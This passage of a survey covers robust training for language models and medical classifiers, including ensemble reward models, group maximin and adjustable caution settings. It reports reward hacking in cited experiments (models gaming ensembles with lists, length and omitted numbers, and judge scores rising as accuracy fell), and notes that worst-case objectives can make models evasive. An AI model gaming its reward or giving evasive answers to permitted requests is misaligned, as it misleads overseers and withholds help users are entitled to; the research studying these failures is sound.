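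With 30% of the preferences flipped, the new method did worse than both alternatives on both measures. It did best of the three at 60%, but at that level the noisy votes favour the worse answer in every pair. For example, an answer that 90% of raters prefer appears to have 42% support. The noisy support for every answer lies between 40% and 60%, so with $\rho=0.1$ the best margin is zero for every pair. The method probably did better there because it learned less from misleading data.

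A second test used data from a maternal health programme whose staff can make only a limited number of live calls each week. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had to turn instructions about whom to prioritise into reward functions for a scheduling program. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons against the reward functions in the data, and the robust method won 35.3%. With 30% of the votes flipped, DPO won 45.0% and the robust method 63.9%. The theory does not predict that the robust method would do far better with corrupted votes than with clean ones, so random variation may account for much of the difference.

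The reward functions are clearer evidence that the robust method is conservative. Both models were asked to favour young and elderly people, and both also gave extra weight to people with little education. Only plain DPO did the same for people with low incomes, so the robust model stayed closer to the instruction.

### An adversary that reweights parts of an answer

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply the worst case inside the model's own answers. They build on a form of RLHF that uses a DPO-trained model to reward each token, which is a word or part of a word. Their training loop has three steps:

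1. Cut each answer into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, at places where the model gave its chosen token a probability below 5%. These places often mark a new step in the reasoning.
2. Compute the average training loss of each span. At the start of an update, this loss is high for spans that turned out worse than the program had predicted.
3. Let the adversary reweight the spans within a divergence ball, and train on the reweighted loss. The $\chi^2$ version uses the mean plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation, as derived earlier for whole examples.

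A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 10,000 maths problems. On MATH-500, a harder set of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 18.0% to 22.4% with the $\chi^2$ ball (22 more problems solved), but only to 18.8% with the Kullback–Leibler ball. On school arithmetic it rose from 73.2% to 78.7% with the $\chi^2$ ball and 77.3% with the Kullback–Leibler ball, and on a Spanish translation from 66.0% to 66.8% and 67.6% respectively. When the adversary could reweight only whole answers, both versions reached 18.6% on MATH-500, so weighting the difficult steps separately seems to help, at least with the $\chi^2$ ball. Training took about 16% longer.

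The results on programming problems are less convincing. Both versions gained more than eight points over the token-level baseline on one benchmark, but simple supervised training gained 8.8 points. Each figure comes from a single training run. More importantly, this adversary never changes the raters' votes, so the method guards against difficult reasoning steps but not against users whose preferences differ from the raters'.

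### Groups, prompts and votes together

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) constructs an ambiguity set with three layers. The adversary may change the proportions of the groups, alter the prompts within each group and flip some of the votes. A separate radius limits each change.

The vote layer lets the adversary flip a fraction $\rho_S$ of the votes for each pair. If $m$ is the margin in favour of the preferred answer, the worst-case loss is

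$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho_S\max(m,0).$$

Without the second term, a pair with a single vote pushes the margin towards infinity. The term keeps the best margin finite, at $\log\frac{1-\rho_S}{\rho_S}$ for $\rho_S$ below one half, which is about 4.6 when $\rho_S$ is 1% and 2.9 when it is 5%. This layer therefore works with single votes, which the method of Kim and colleagues uses without correction.

For the prompt layer, the program searches for a harmful change to the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. This search uses a transport ball, with a penalty on the size of the change. The group layer then raises the weights of groups with high losses, as group DRO did on Waterbirds. The three layers are independent, so the adversary can combine the worst prompts with the worst votes even if they never occur together in reality. The rectangular sets for maze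 agents had the same drawback.

Jian and Yang tested the method on short texts labelled by emotion. They clustered the examples into six groups, then changed the group proportions, replaced words in prompts with synonyms and altered the reward function that determined the preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that a Qwen model with half a billion parameters ranked correctly.

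| Active layers | Worst group, no shift | Average, all three shifts | Worst group, all three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 77.78 | 82.60 | 76.40 |
| Groups | 77.27 | 82.06 | 76.11 |
| Prompts | 83.77 | 84.37 | 79.65 |
| Votes | 78.28 | 83.24 | 76.11 |
| All | 85.12 | 85.25 | 79.94 |

The full method performed best, but changes to the prompts accounted for nearly all of the gain on the worst group. The group layer alone did not improve worst-group accuracy under the combined shift. On the same measure, two earlier robust methods scored 79.13% and 81.16% with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, below plain DPO's 82.61%.

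When an attacker poisoned the data by flipping votes at random, a method designed for random flips did best, but the three-layer method did best when the attacker flipped many of the most clear-cut preferences. On general benchmarks, the three-layer method's largest gain with an 8-billion-parameter model was in following instructions, where its score rose from 75.4% to 79.6%. With the same radius, the other five scores rose by at most 1.2 points.

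Guarding against shift can also increase the amount of data needed. Jian and Yang's bound on the error in the learned parameters falls as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Sahu and Wells prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for a different robust method, which fits differences in reward by regression. Halving that bound takes only four times as much data, as in ordinary RLHF under favourable conditions. Both results assume a simplified, log-linear language model.

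### The lowest score in an ensemble

These methods prepare the model for different votes, prompts or reasoning steps, but a reward model can still be wrong about new kinds of answer. The guarantee for maze agents had a similar gap, because it assumed that the programmed reward was right even in rare levels. One remedy is to train several reward models, treat each as a possible account of what people want, and score every answer by the lowest:

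$$R_{\min}(x,y)=\min_i R_i(x,y).$$

Here the adversary picks a reward function instead of a data distribution. It can pick a different function for each answer, so the objective is at least as pessimistic as it would be if the adversary had to pick one function for the whole model.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a large reward model in place of human raters, so that they could measure true quality exactly. They trained five smaller reward models on its preference labels, after reversing a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, true quality did not decline when answers were selected by the lowest of the five scores, but it eventually declined when they were selected by the average. Final quality was up to about 75% higher than with a single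 reward model.

In reinforcement learning, optimising the lowest score from several reward models reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which substantially reduced performance.

Taking the ensemble's minimum score protects against an overrated answer only if at least one member does not overrate it. All five members started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons, so they were likely to share mistakes. The experiment could not test how the ensemble performs when raters make typically human mistakes, because another network produced the "human" votes.

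Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. Summaries chosen by best-of-$n$ sampling with a single large reward model beat the original language model's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons. The win rate was 87.3% when using the average of five reward models with the same pretraining, and 90% when using the average of five with different pretraining. Taking the minimum was worse overall than using the average, the median or the average minus the standard deviation, though it slightly beat the average for smaller reward models on the summaries.

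Several kinds of reward hacking persisted with every ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data, but about 50% of the model's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when models were trained for quality. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which reduces the chance of error. In each case, all the reward models in the ensemble scored the changed outputs higher.

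### Errors that every member shares

Suppose reward model $j$ gives an answer the score $r_j=q+c+u_j$, where $q$ is the true quality, $c$ an error common to all the models and $u_j$ an error of its own. Then

$$\min_j r_j = q+c+\min_j u_j.$$

The average contains the same $c$, so neither rule can remove it. Disagreement between the models depends only on the $u_j$, so if long answers have a high $c$, the models can agree closely and all be wrong about them.

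Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone aren't enough to detect an error that all the evaluators share. If every answer's true quality were higher by some amount and the shared error lower by the same amount, the scores would stay the same. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks the answer to a maths problem.

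They also calculate how much independent information an ensemble contains. If $J$ judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of $\kappa$, their average is as reliable as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\kappa}$$

independent judges. In one test, four reward models were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Even an endless supply of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1.8.

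*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar result for the trained model. As an ensemble of $n$ unbiased reward models grows, the trained model's quality approaches the best achievable at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. If the reward models share a bias, training converges at the same rate to the model that this bias favours.

Using judges from different developers has not solved the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on maths problems to maximise the average verdict of four models from different families. One of the four was the model itself. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the average verdict kept improving.

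Ensembles at least need less compute than they used to. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output layers worked about as well as three separate reward models.

The evidence for taking the minimum has not become stronger since 2023. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Using the minimum score instead gave 10.8%, a difference of one problem, and the best single model gave 7.5%. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so every rule failed on most of the problems where a correct choice was possible. The language model that wrote the answers was very weak, and the rules might rank differently with a stronger one.

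### An arbitrary zero point

Taking the lowest score would have another problem even if the reward models shared no errors. Suppose two reward functions score answers A and B as follows.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Lowest score | Function 2 plus 5 | New lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Maximin picks the answer whose lowest score is highest, which is B. Adding 5 to both of function 2's scores switches maximin's choice to A, even though it doesn't change any preference. Function 2 still ranks B above A by one point, and the Bradley–Terry formula still predicts that 27% of raters with these preferences would pick A.

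Comparisons determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can add a different constant for each prompt and fit the data equally well. This is harmless with a single reward model, but in an ensemble the constants determine which member gives the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and minimum of the members' scores "meaningless" if the members have different constants.

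The proposed solution adds a small penalty that pushes the two rewards in each training pair towards a sum of zero. In the example, exact centring would give A scores of 1 and −0.5, and B scores of −1 and 0.5, so maximin would choose A. This makes the result reproducible, but it still depends on a convention, because the zero point depends on which answers were compared. Reward models trained on direct ratings, such as whether a summary is accurate, don't have this problem, because the ratings fix the zero point.

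Minimax regret compares how far A and B fall below the best score under each function. Under function 1, the regret is 0 for A and 2 for B. Under function 2, it is 1 for A and 0 for B, with or without the added 5. The highest regret is 1 for A and 2 for B, so minimax regret chooses A both times.

Regret still depends on the scale. If all of function 2's scores were three times as high, A's regret would be 3 and minimax regret would choose B. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the scale, though, because tripling a difference in scores changes the predicted rate at which raters pick the higher-scoring answer. Regret also depends on the list of candidates, as in the earlier example of three models, so adding a third answer could change the choice between A and B.

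### Reference points and inaction

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) addresses the same difficulty in planning. Its method treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what they wanted, given the environment they had in mind. According to *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), the method computes the probability that each candidate reward function is the intended one, then avoids actions whose value is uncertain. Maximising expected reward would ignore this uncertainty, because it gives the same plan as maximising the average of the candidate functions. One alternative is to maximise the worst-case reward.

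The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* says that "rewards need a reference point" and considers three: the initial state, the features the agent encountered in training, and the average features over all possible routes. Under each candidate reward function, a route's score is its reward minus the reward of the reference point.

The choice of reference point can reverse the worst-case plan. Suppose a robot was trained on paths, which are worth 1 point per step, and is now on ice, which may be worth 2 points or −10 per step. If the reference is the initial state, staying on the ice scores 0 whichever value is correct, while moving to the path scores −1 or 11, so the worst-case plan is to stay. If the reference is the training environment, moving scores 0 whichever value is correct, while staying scores 1 or −11, so the worst-case plan is to move. Moving is also the minimax-regret plan, because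 its highest regret is 1, compared with 11 for staying.

The reference option always scores zero. Under maximin, the agent therefore chooses another option only if it is better than the reference under every candidate function. This is sensible if the reference is known to be safe, but the more candidate functions there are, the more often the agent will stay with the reference. The unsolvable maze levels had a similar effect, because they made standing still as good as any other policy.

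For a language model, the corresponding option may be an evasive answer. Suppose it scores 0 under every reward function, while a direct answer scores 4 under one and −1 under another. Maximin selects the evasive answer, even though the direct answer's possible gain is four times its possible loss. Minimax regret selects the direct answer, whose highest regret is 1, compared with 4 for the evasive answer. If a third function gave the direct answer −6, minimax regret would select the evasive answer too. Regret includes the benefit lost by evading, so minimising the highest regret leads to caution when the possible harm is larger than that benefit.

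Coste and colleagues did not measure whether worst-case training makes real models evasive, but they warn that using the lowest score can reduce performance because it is so conservative. In the work of Eisenstein and colleagues, models trained against an average score wrote shorter summaries without numbers, so a reward for accuracy can produce vague answers even without a worst-case rule.

### Maximin over groups of people

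Reward functions can also differ because people do. If $r_g$ describes the preferences of group $g$, a developer can train for

$$\max_\pi\,\min_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big].$$

Sahu and Wells describe a 2024 method, usually called MaxMin-RLHF, that estimates a mixture of reward models from preference comparisons instead of fitting one model to everybody. It then trains the language model for the group with the lowest expected reward.

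The case for maximin is that ordinary training can override a minority's preferences. Suppose 90% of users like tables and choose them over plain text 80% of the time. The other 10% use screen readers and choose plain text 90% of the time. In the pooled data, tables win 73% of comparisons. A single reward function fitted to these data prefers tables, and a model that maximises it will use them for everyone, despite the minority's strong and consistent preference for plain text. Maximin prevents this by not letting good service to one group compensate for poor service to another. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar principle for social institutions, that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the least advantaged.

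The objection is that the group with the lowest score then determines how the model treats everyone. Suppose three groups give these average rewards to two styles of answer.

| Style | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Guarded | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Maximin selects the guarded style, which scores one point higher than the direct style for group 3 and five points lower for each of the other groups. It would do so even if group 3 were one user in a thousand. This is the same problem as in the noisy laboratory, because group 3 is hard to please under either style. Its best available score is 3, so the regrets are 0, 0 and 1 for the direct style and 5, 5 and 0 for the guarded style, and minimax regret selects the direct style.

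Comparisons cannot show that a score of 2 for group 3 is really worse than a score of 4 for group 1, because the zero point of each group's function is arbitrary. If the reward model had added 8 to both of group 3's scores, maximin would have chosen the direct style. Comparisons therefore cannot support a defence of maximin on the grounds that group 3 is badly off and deserves priority. Group DRO on bird photographs did not have this problem, since an error rate of 40% means the same thing for every group. A developer who wants to help the worst-off users needs a measure with a common scale, such as the satisfaction ratings and retention rates that Hashimoto and colleagues used for autocomplete.

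Much of the conflict disappears if the model can infer what each user wants. It can then give tables to some users and plain text to others, just as an agent that sees the whole maze can act well in every level. The trade-off remains when the prompt doesn't indicate the user's preference, or when one answer has to serve everyone.

Experiments on preference data so far give little support to the group layer. In Jian and Yang's tests on two small models, protecting only the worst group changed worst-group accuracy by between −0.5 and 1.3 points compared with plain DPO. But their groups were clusters of similar texts, and preferences may not have differed much between them. Groups of people with opposed preferences would be a better test, but someone would have to decide which groups to list. Any added group may score lower than the rest, and maximin optimises for the lowest score, so a single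 small group with unusual preferences can change the model's behaviour for all users.

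## A medical model whose users choose how cautious it should be

A developer who trains a language model for its worst-served group decides the trade-off between groups for every user. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) propose leaving that decision to the model's users. In their example, an engineer trains a model for medical software on data from hospitals across Europe. The engineer doesn't know whether the doctors who use it will work in Europe, or how cautious they will want it to be.

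Suppose there are ten hospitals and two candidate models. Model A has an error rate of 6% at nine hospitals and 46% at the tenth. Model B has an error rate of 12% everywhere. Average-case training selects A, with a mean error of 10%, and worst-case training selects B. More data from the same hospitals would give more precise estimates of these rates, but would not determine which model is better.

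Singh and colleagues therefore regard the choice as a value judgement and think the engineer is the wrong person to make it. Doctors have the medical knowledge and will work with the results. The engineer could consult them, but engineers and doctors usually work at different institutions, so this may be slow, expensive or impossible. Another doctor might also choose differently.

This is a fair description of the choice between A and B. But under the proposal, the engineer still decides which ten hospitals to include and whether a small clinic counts as much as a large university hospital, and those decisions involve values too.

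### An adjustable level of caution

The method starts from a credal set, another name for an ambiguity set. One model ranks above another only if its risk is at least as low under every distribution in the set. A model with an error rate of 13% everywhere would rank below B, but neither A nor B ranks above the other. The ranking is partial, so someone has to add a further judgement.

Users could specify how cautious the model should be by giving each hospital a weight. Singh and colleagues reject this because the weights would be hard to interpret, and users might favour the hospitals where the model already does well. Their method instead has one setting, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. It uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the risks over the worst fraction $1-\lambda$ of hospitals. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the ordinary average over all hospitals, and setting it to 1 gives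 the risk at the worst hospital alone.

Model A's combined risk, in per cent, is $6+4/(1-\lambda)$ for $\lambda$ up to 0.9 and 46 above that. Model B's is always 12. The two are equal at $\lambda=1/3$, so a doctor should get A if they choose a lower setting and B if they choose a higher one.

### One network for all levels

Training a separate model for every level would be expensive. Singh and colleagues train a single network $h(x,\lambda)$ that receives the level as a second input and adjusts its internal calculations accordingly. The objective is

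$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim Q}\Big[\rho_\lambda\big(R_1(h(\cdot,\lambda)),\dots,R_d(h(\cdot,\lambda))\big)\Big],$$

where $R_i$ is the risk at hospital $i$, $\rho_\lambda$ is the CVaR and $Q$ is a distribution over levels. If the network could represent the best model for every level, any $Q$ that covers all the levels would work. Real networks have limited capacity, so $Q$ affects which levels they serve well. Even a uniform $Q$ is not neutral, the paper argues, because it expresses a definite belief that all levels are equally likely.

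At each step, the training program therefore chooses the $Q$ that makes the averaged gradient shortest. Suppose there are two levels, with gradients $(5,1)$ for the average-case loss and $(-1,1)$ for the worst-case loss. A small step against their plain average, $(2,1)$, lowers the first loss but raises the second. Weighting the gradients 1/6 and 5/6 instead gives $(0,1)$, the shortest possible average, and a small step against it lowers both losses equally. Singh and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses, a suitably small step against the shortest average improves some levels without making any other worse. In practice the program estimates $Q$ from a sample of levels, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

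They also bound how far the network falls short of the best model for the user's level. With $n$ examples per hospital and $m$ sampled levels, the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt m$. But the proof assumes that the combined risk is linear in the hospitals' risks, which is true of the plain average but not of CVaR in general, so the bound does not fully cover the method as they use it.

### Simulated lines, bicycles and coloured digits

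None of the experiments uses hospital data. The first simulates 250 training domains and 250 test domains, each with a linear relationship between input and output. The slope is close to 1 in about half of the domains and close to −1 in the rest. The second predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the weather. It uses 17,379 records, training on the four seasons of one year and testing on those of the next.

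Regret here is how far a method's combined risk exceeds that of a model trained for the user's chosen level. The table gives each method's largest regret across all levels. The units differ between the two tasks.

| Training | Simulated lines | Bicycle rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Average case only | 6.18 | 4.81 |
| Worst case only | 2.01 | 0.66 |
| One network, uniform $Q$ | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| One network, adaptive $Q$ | 0.87 and 0.56 | 0.42 |

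The adaptive method has two figures for the simulation because the paper compares it separately with the single-level models and the uniform network. It had the lowest regret in both tasks, and on the rentals it even beat models trained specifically for the more cautious levels. Singh and colleagues explain that a specialised cautious model in effect discards the data from the easier seasons, whereas the shared network learns from all of them. With only four training seasons, though, every setting from 0.75 upwards refers to the same worst season, so this is a limited test of a continuous scale.

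The third experiment uses a version of Colored MNIST, the coloured digits mentioned earlier. A digit's shape indicates the right class 75% of the time. In seven of the ten training domains, colour is strongly linked to class, in the same direction each time. The table gives percentage accuracy on three test domains and includes a quantile method described below.

| Method | Usual colour link | No colour link | Reversed colour link |
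|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Group DRO | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 |
| Quantile method | 67.8 | 69.1 | 72.1 |
| Adjustable network | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 |

The comparison favours the adjustable network, because the last row uses $\lambda=0$ for the first domain and a value near 1 for the other two, while every other row describes one fixed model. A developer who supplied both the ERM and group DRO models, with a switch between them, would match or beat the adjustable network on the first and last domains, but not on the middle one. The experiment shows that one network can produce both behaviours, but users benefit only if they know which to select.

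The setting also does not protect against domains outside the mixtures of the training data, so a doctor at a new kind of hospital could choose maximum caution and still be unprotected. When both training domains had the usual colour link and the test domain reversed it, the adjustable network reached 28.4% at best, about the same as ERM's 27.9%. Adding a penalty for differences in risk between domains raised this to 71.4%.

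### What sharing one model costs

More detailed measurements of this downside come from language models. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 70-million-parameter model that takes the level of caution as an input. Here CVaR averages over the worst fraction of the model's possible answers to a prompt. They trained the model at five levels of caution and tested it at four others in between.

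The shared model scored between 8.54 and 9.19 on a test of harmlessness, depending on the level. Separate models trained for those levels scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher, which is well within the variation between runs. The shared model needed about 1% more parameters and took about 8% longer to train than a model for one fixed level.

Adjusting the level also brought little benefit on this test, because a fixed model trained for the worst 10% of answers came within 0.1 of the specialised models at all four levels. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the fixed cautious model scored 0.79 at the least cautious level tested and the shared model scored 0.90, but scores varied by about 0.2 between runs.

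### Minimising a quantile of the risk

A developer can also avoid the single worst case by ignoring a small share of the hospitals. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that hospitals are random draws from some population $D$ and solve

$$\min_\theta\; \min\Big\{t:\ \Pr_{e\sim D}\big(R_e(\theta)\le t\big)\ge\tau\Big\}.$$

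With $\tau=0.9$, each model is scored by the lowest error rate that it stays within at 90% of hospitals. This selects model A, whose error is 6% at nine of the ten. A would still be selected if it were wrong about every patient at the tenth. A quantile objective therefore limits how many hospitals can have a high error rate, but not how high that rate can be. CVaR over the worst 10% of hospitals would instead score A by its error at the tenth hospital.

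The training program estimates the quantile by fitting a smooth curve to the risks at the known hospitals, which allows for risks higher than any observed there. The guarantee assumes that the hospitals used for training and those where the model is deployed are independent draws from the same population. To come closer to this, Eastwood and colleagues suggest training on data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals before deploying the model nationwide. They concede that hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that new ones will open. Even with perfect random sampling, a fixed model that meets its target at 90 of 100 hospitals could plausibly meet it at anywhere from about 82% to 95% of all hospitals.

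Singh and colleagues object to assuming a probability distribution over candidate distributions. They cite an argument by the statistician Peter Walley which implies that it reduces to a single distribution, so the learner has in effect assumed away the uncertainty about where the model will be used. This is right for average risk, which equals the risk on one mixture of hospitals, but less convincing for a quantile, which depends on how the risk varies between hospitals.

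The results are good on datasets with many domains. On wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras, training with $\tau=0.9$ lowered the 90th percentile of the loss to 1.81, compared with 2.73 for ERM and 3.36 for group DRO. The average loss was also lower, at 0.98 compared with 1.31 for ERM. On a dataset of molecules, training with $\tau=0.99$ lowered the loss in the worst test domain from 16.04 to 7.16 and barely changed the average. But these domains contained only 3.6 molecules on average, so much of the variation between them may be due to chance.

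*DomainBed* datasets have only four or six domains each, too few to measure a quantile. On five of these datasets, the method averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ERM. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument for judging models by the quantiles of their risk.

### Adapting to unlabelled scans

Instead of preparing for every hospital, a model can adjust to the one where it is installed. In test-time adaptation, as *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) defines it, a model trained on labelled data adapts to unlabelled data that may come from a different distribution. A well-known method, *Tent* (2020), adjusts the layers that rescale a network's internal signals, so as to minimise the entropy of its predictions,

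$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, so the method makes predictions more confident.

Entropy falls just as much when the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The method therefore relies on confident predictions usually being right in the new hospital. Unlabelled scans alone cannot show whether the relation between scans and diagnoses has changed.

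*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods on seven kinds of medical image. The task was to outline organs or diseased tissue, and the Dice score measured overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 1. Fifteen methods improved the score on images of the retina, but only six did on microscope images of tissue.

In *MedAdaptAgent*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved networks of one standard design to new data in ten cases. The table compares four label-free methods with training on a few local labels. The agent in the last row uses a language model to choose adaptation methods and test the results.

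| Adaptation | Labelled images | Mean Dice score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.483 | – |
| Recomputed normalisation | 0 | 0.439 | 6 |
| Tent | 0 | 0.457 | 6 |
| SAR | 0 | 0.278 | 7 |
| EATA | 0 | 0.277 | 7 |
| Partial fine-tuning | 5 | 0.737 | 1 |
| Agent's choice of method | 20 | 0.774 | 0 |

Choosing between the adapted models by their confidence did not solve the problem. That rule replaced nine of the ten original models and made five cases worse. The gains from labels are large, but the test may exaggerate them because images from the same patient could appear in both the adaptation and test data.

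*WISE-ATTA* (2026) reports that label-free adaptation can become unstable under long or severe shifts as errors accumulate, and recommends occasionally asking for labels. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) analyses theoretically how adaptation is limited by the shift itself, dependence between successive cases and imperfect substitutes for labels.

### Axioms for maximin, and Harsanyi's objection

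Letting users choose how cautious a model should be doesn't settle whether a rational person should care about the worst case at all. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler defended doing so in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). They consider a person choosing between acts whose results depend on an unknown state, as a model's accuracy depends on the hospital. Several of their axioms are standard. The person ranks all acts consistently, strictly prefers some act to another, does not reverse a strict preference because of a tiny change, and never ranks one act below another if its results are at least as good in every state.

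Two further axioms distinguish their theory from ordinary expected utility. Under certainty independence, a person's preference between two acts stays the same when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with the same guaranteed result. Expected utility requires this for mixing with any third act. Under uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two acts finds any mixture of them at least as good as either.

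Suppose one model works only with new scanners and another only with old ones, and a doctor has no idea which kind the hospital owns. Each model is worth 100 with the right scanner and 0 with the wrong one, and an equal mixture of the two is worth 50 with either scanner. A doctor who maximises expected utility and values the two models equally must value the mixture the same as each model. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow the doctor to prefer the mixture's certain 50.

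They prove that a person satisfies all the axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ and some closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions represent the person's ranking by

$$\min_{P\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

for each act $f$. The set comes from the person's own preferences, so it reflects caution as well as information. This supports Singh and colleagues, since two doctors with the same data can reasonably have different sets. Because CVaR is itself a worst case over reweightings, each value of $\lambda$ is also a maximin rule, and changing the setting only changes the size of the set.

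Leonid Hurwicz had proposed a different compromise in 1951, which gives weight $h$ to the worst result and $1-h$ to the best. Model A then scores $6+40h$, so a doctor would choose it over B when $h$ is below 0.15. A's score would be the same if nine hospitals had the 46% error rate instead of one, because the rule uses only the best and worst results. The rule can also violate uncertainty aversion. In the scanner example, each model is worth $100(1-h)$, so a doctor with $h$ below one half prefers either gamble to the certain 50. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* also keeps both ends of the range of expected losses, but treats them as complementary objectives and does not fix a weight.

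In a 1975 critique of Rawls, John Harsanyi objected that maximin makes choices depend on very improbable outcomes. Under maximin, someone with a tedious job offer in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the better job because the plane to Chicago might crash. Similarly, if only one hospital in a thousand were bad, worst-case training would still select model B and double the error rate at the other 999.

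Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory can avoid this, because the set $C$ need not include a distribution under which the plane is certain to crash. Harsanyi's objection does apply to group DRO, whose adversary can put all the weight on one hospital, but a lower setting weakens the objection. With $\lambda=0.9$, the worst 100 of the thousand hospitals have an average error of 6.4% under model A, so even a fairly cautious doctor would choose A. Harsanyi preferred to maximise expected utility, but that requires a probability for each kind of hospital, which the engineer in the example does not have.

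### What the user knows

Leaving the choice to doctors makes most sense if they know something that the engineer doesn't. They usually know their scanners, their patients and how harmful a missed diagnosis would be. But the best setting also depends on whether their hospital's cases are easier or harder for the model than those from the training hospitals, and a doctor may not know that. Singh and colleagues suggest a high setting for users who are unsure and expect unfamiliar conditions. The engineer could have trained for the worst case for these users instead of offering them a choice. Many others will probably leave the setting at its default, which the engineer has to choose.

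Singh and colleagues acknowledge that users may struggle to express their caution as a number. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes learning a related preference from users' choices in particular cases. In each case, users say which of two classifiers they prefer, where a classifier can return several possible labels. Some comparisons have no obvious answer, such as a single wrong label against a longer list that also omits the correct one.

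A single number can also combine two different concerns. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses separate parameters for caution about bad outcomes under a known distribution and for ignorance of the distribution. A doctor may be very worried about rare errors while knowing the hospital well, or the reverse. Separate parameters can express this, but the doctor then has to choose both.

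Labelled cases from the hospital itself would reduce the guesswork. In 20 such cases, model A would make about one error at a hospital that suits it and about nine at one that doesn't, while model B would make two or three. Twenty cases are therefore enough to show that model A is failing, but not to distinguish reliably between error rates of 6% and 12%. The hospital could also use these cases to retrain the model, which brought large gains in the experiments of Gu and colleagues. The adjustable setting is most useful to a hospital that has no labelled cases but has a doctor who knows how the hospital differs from those in the training data.
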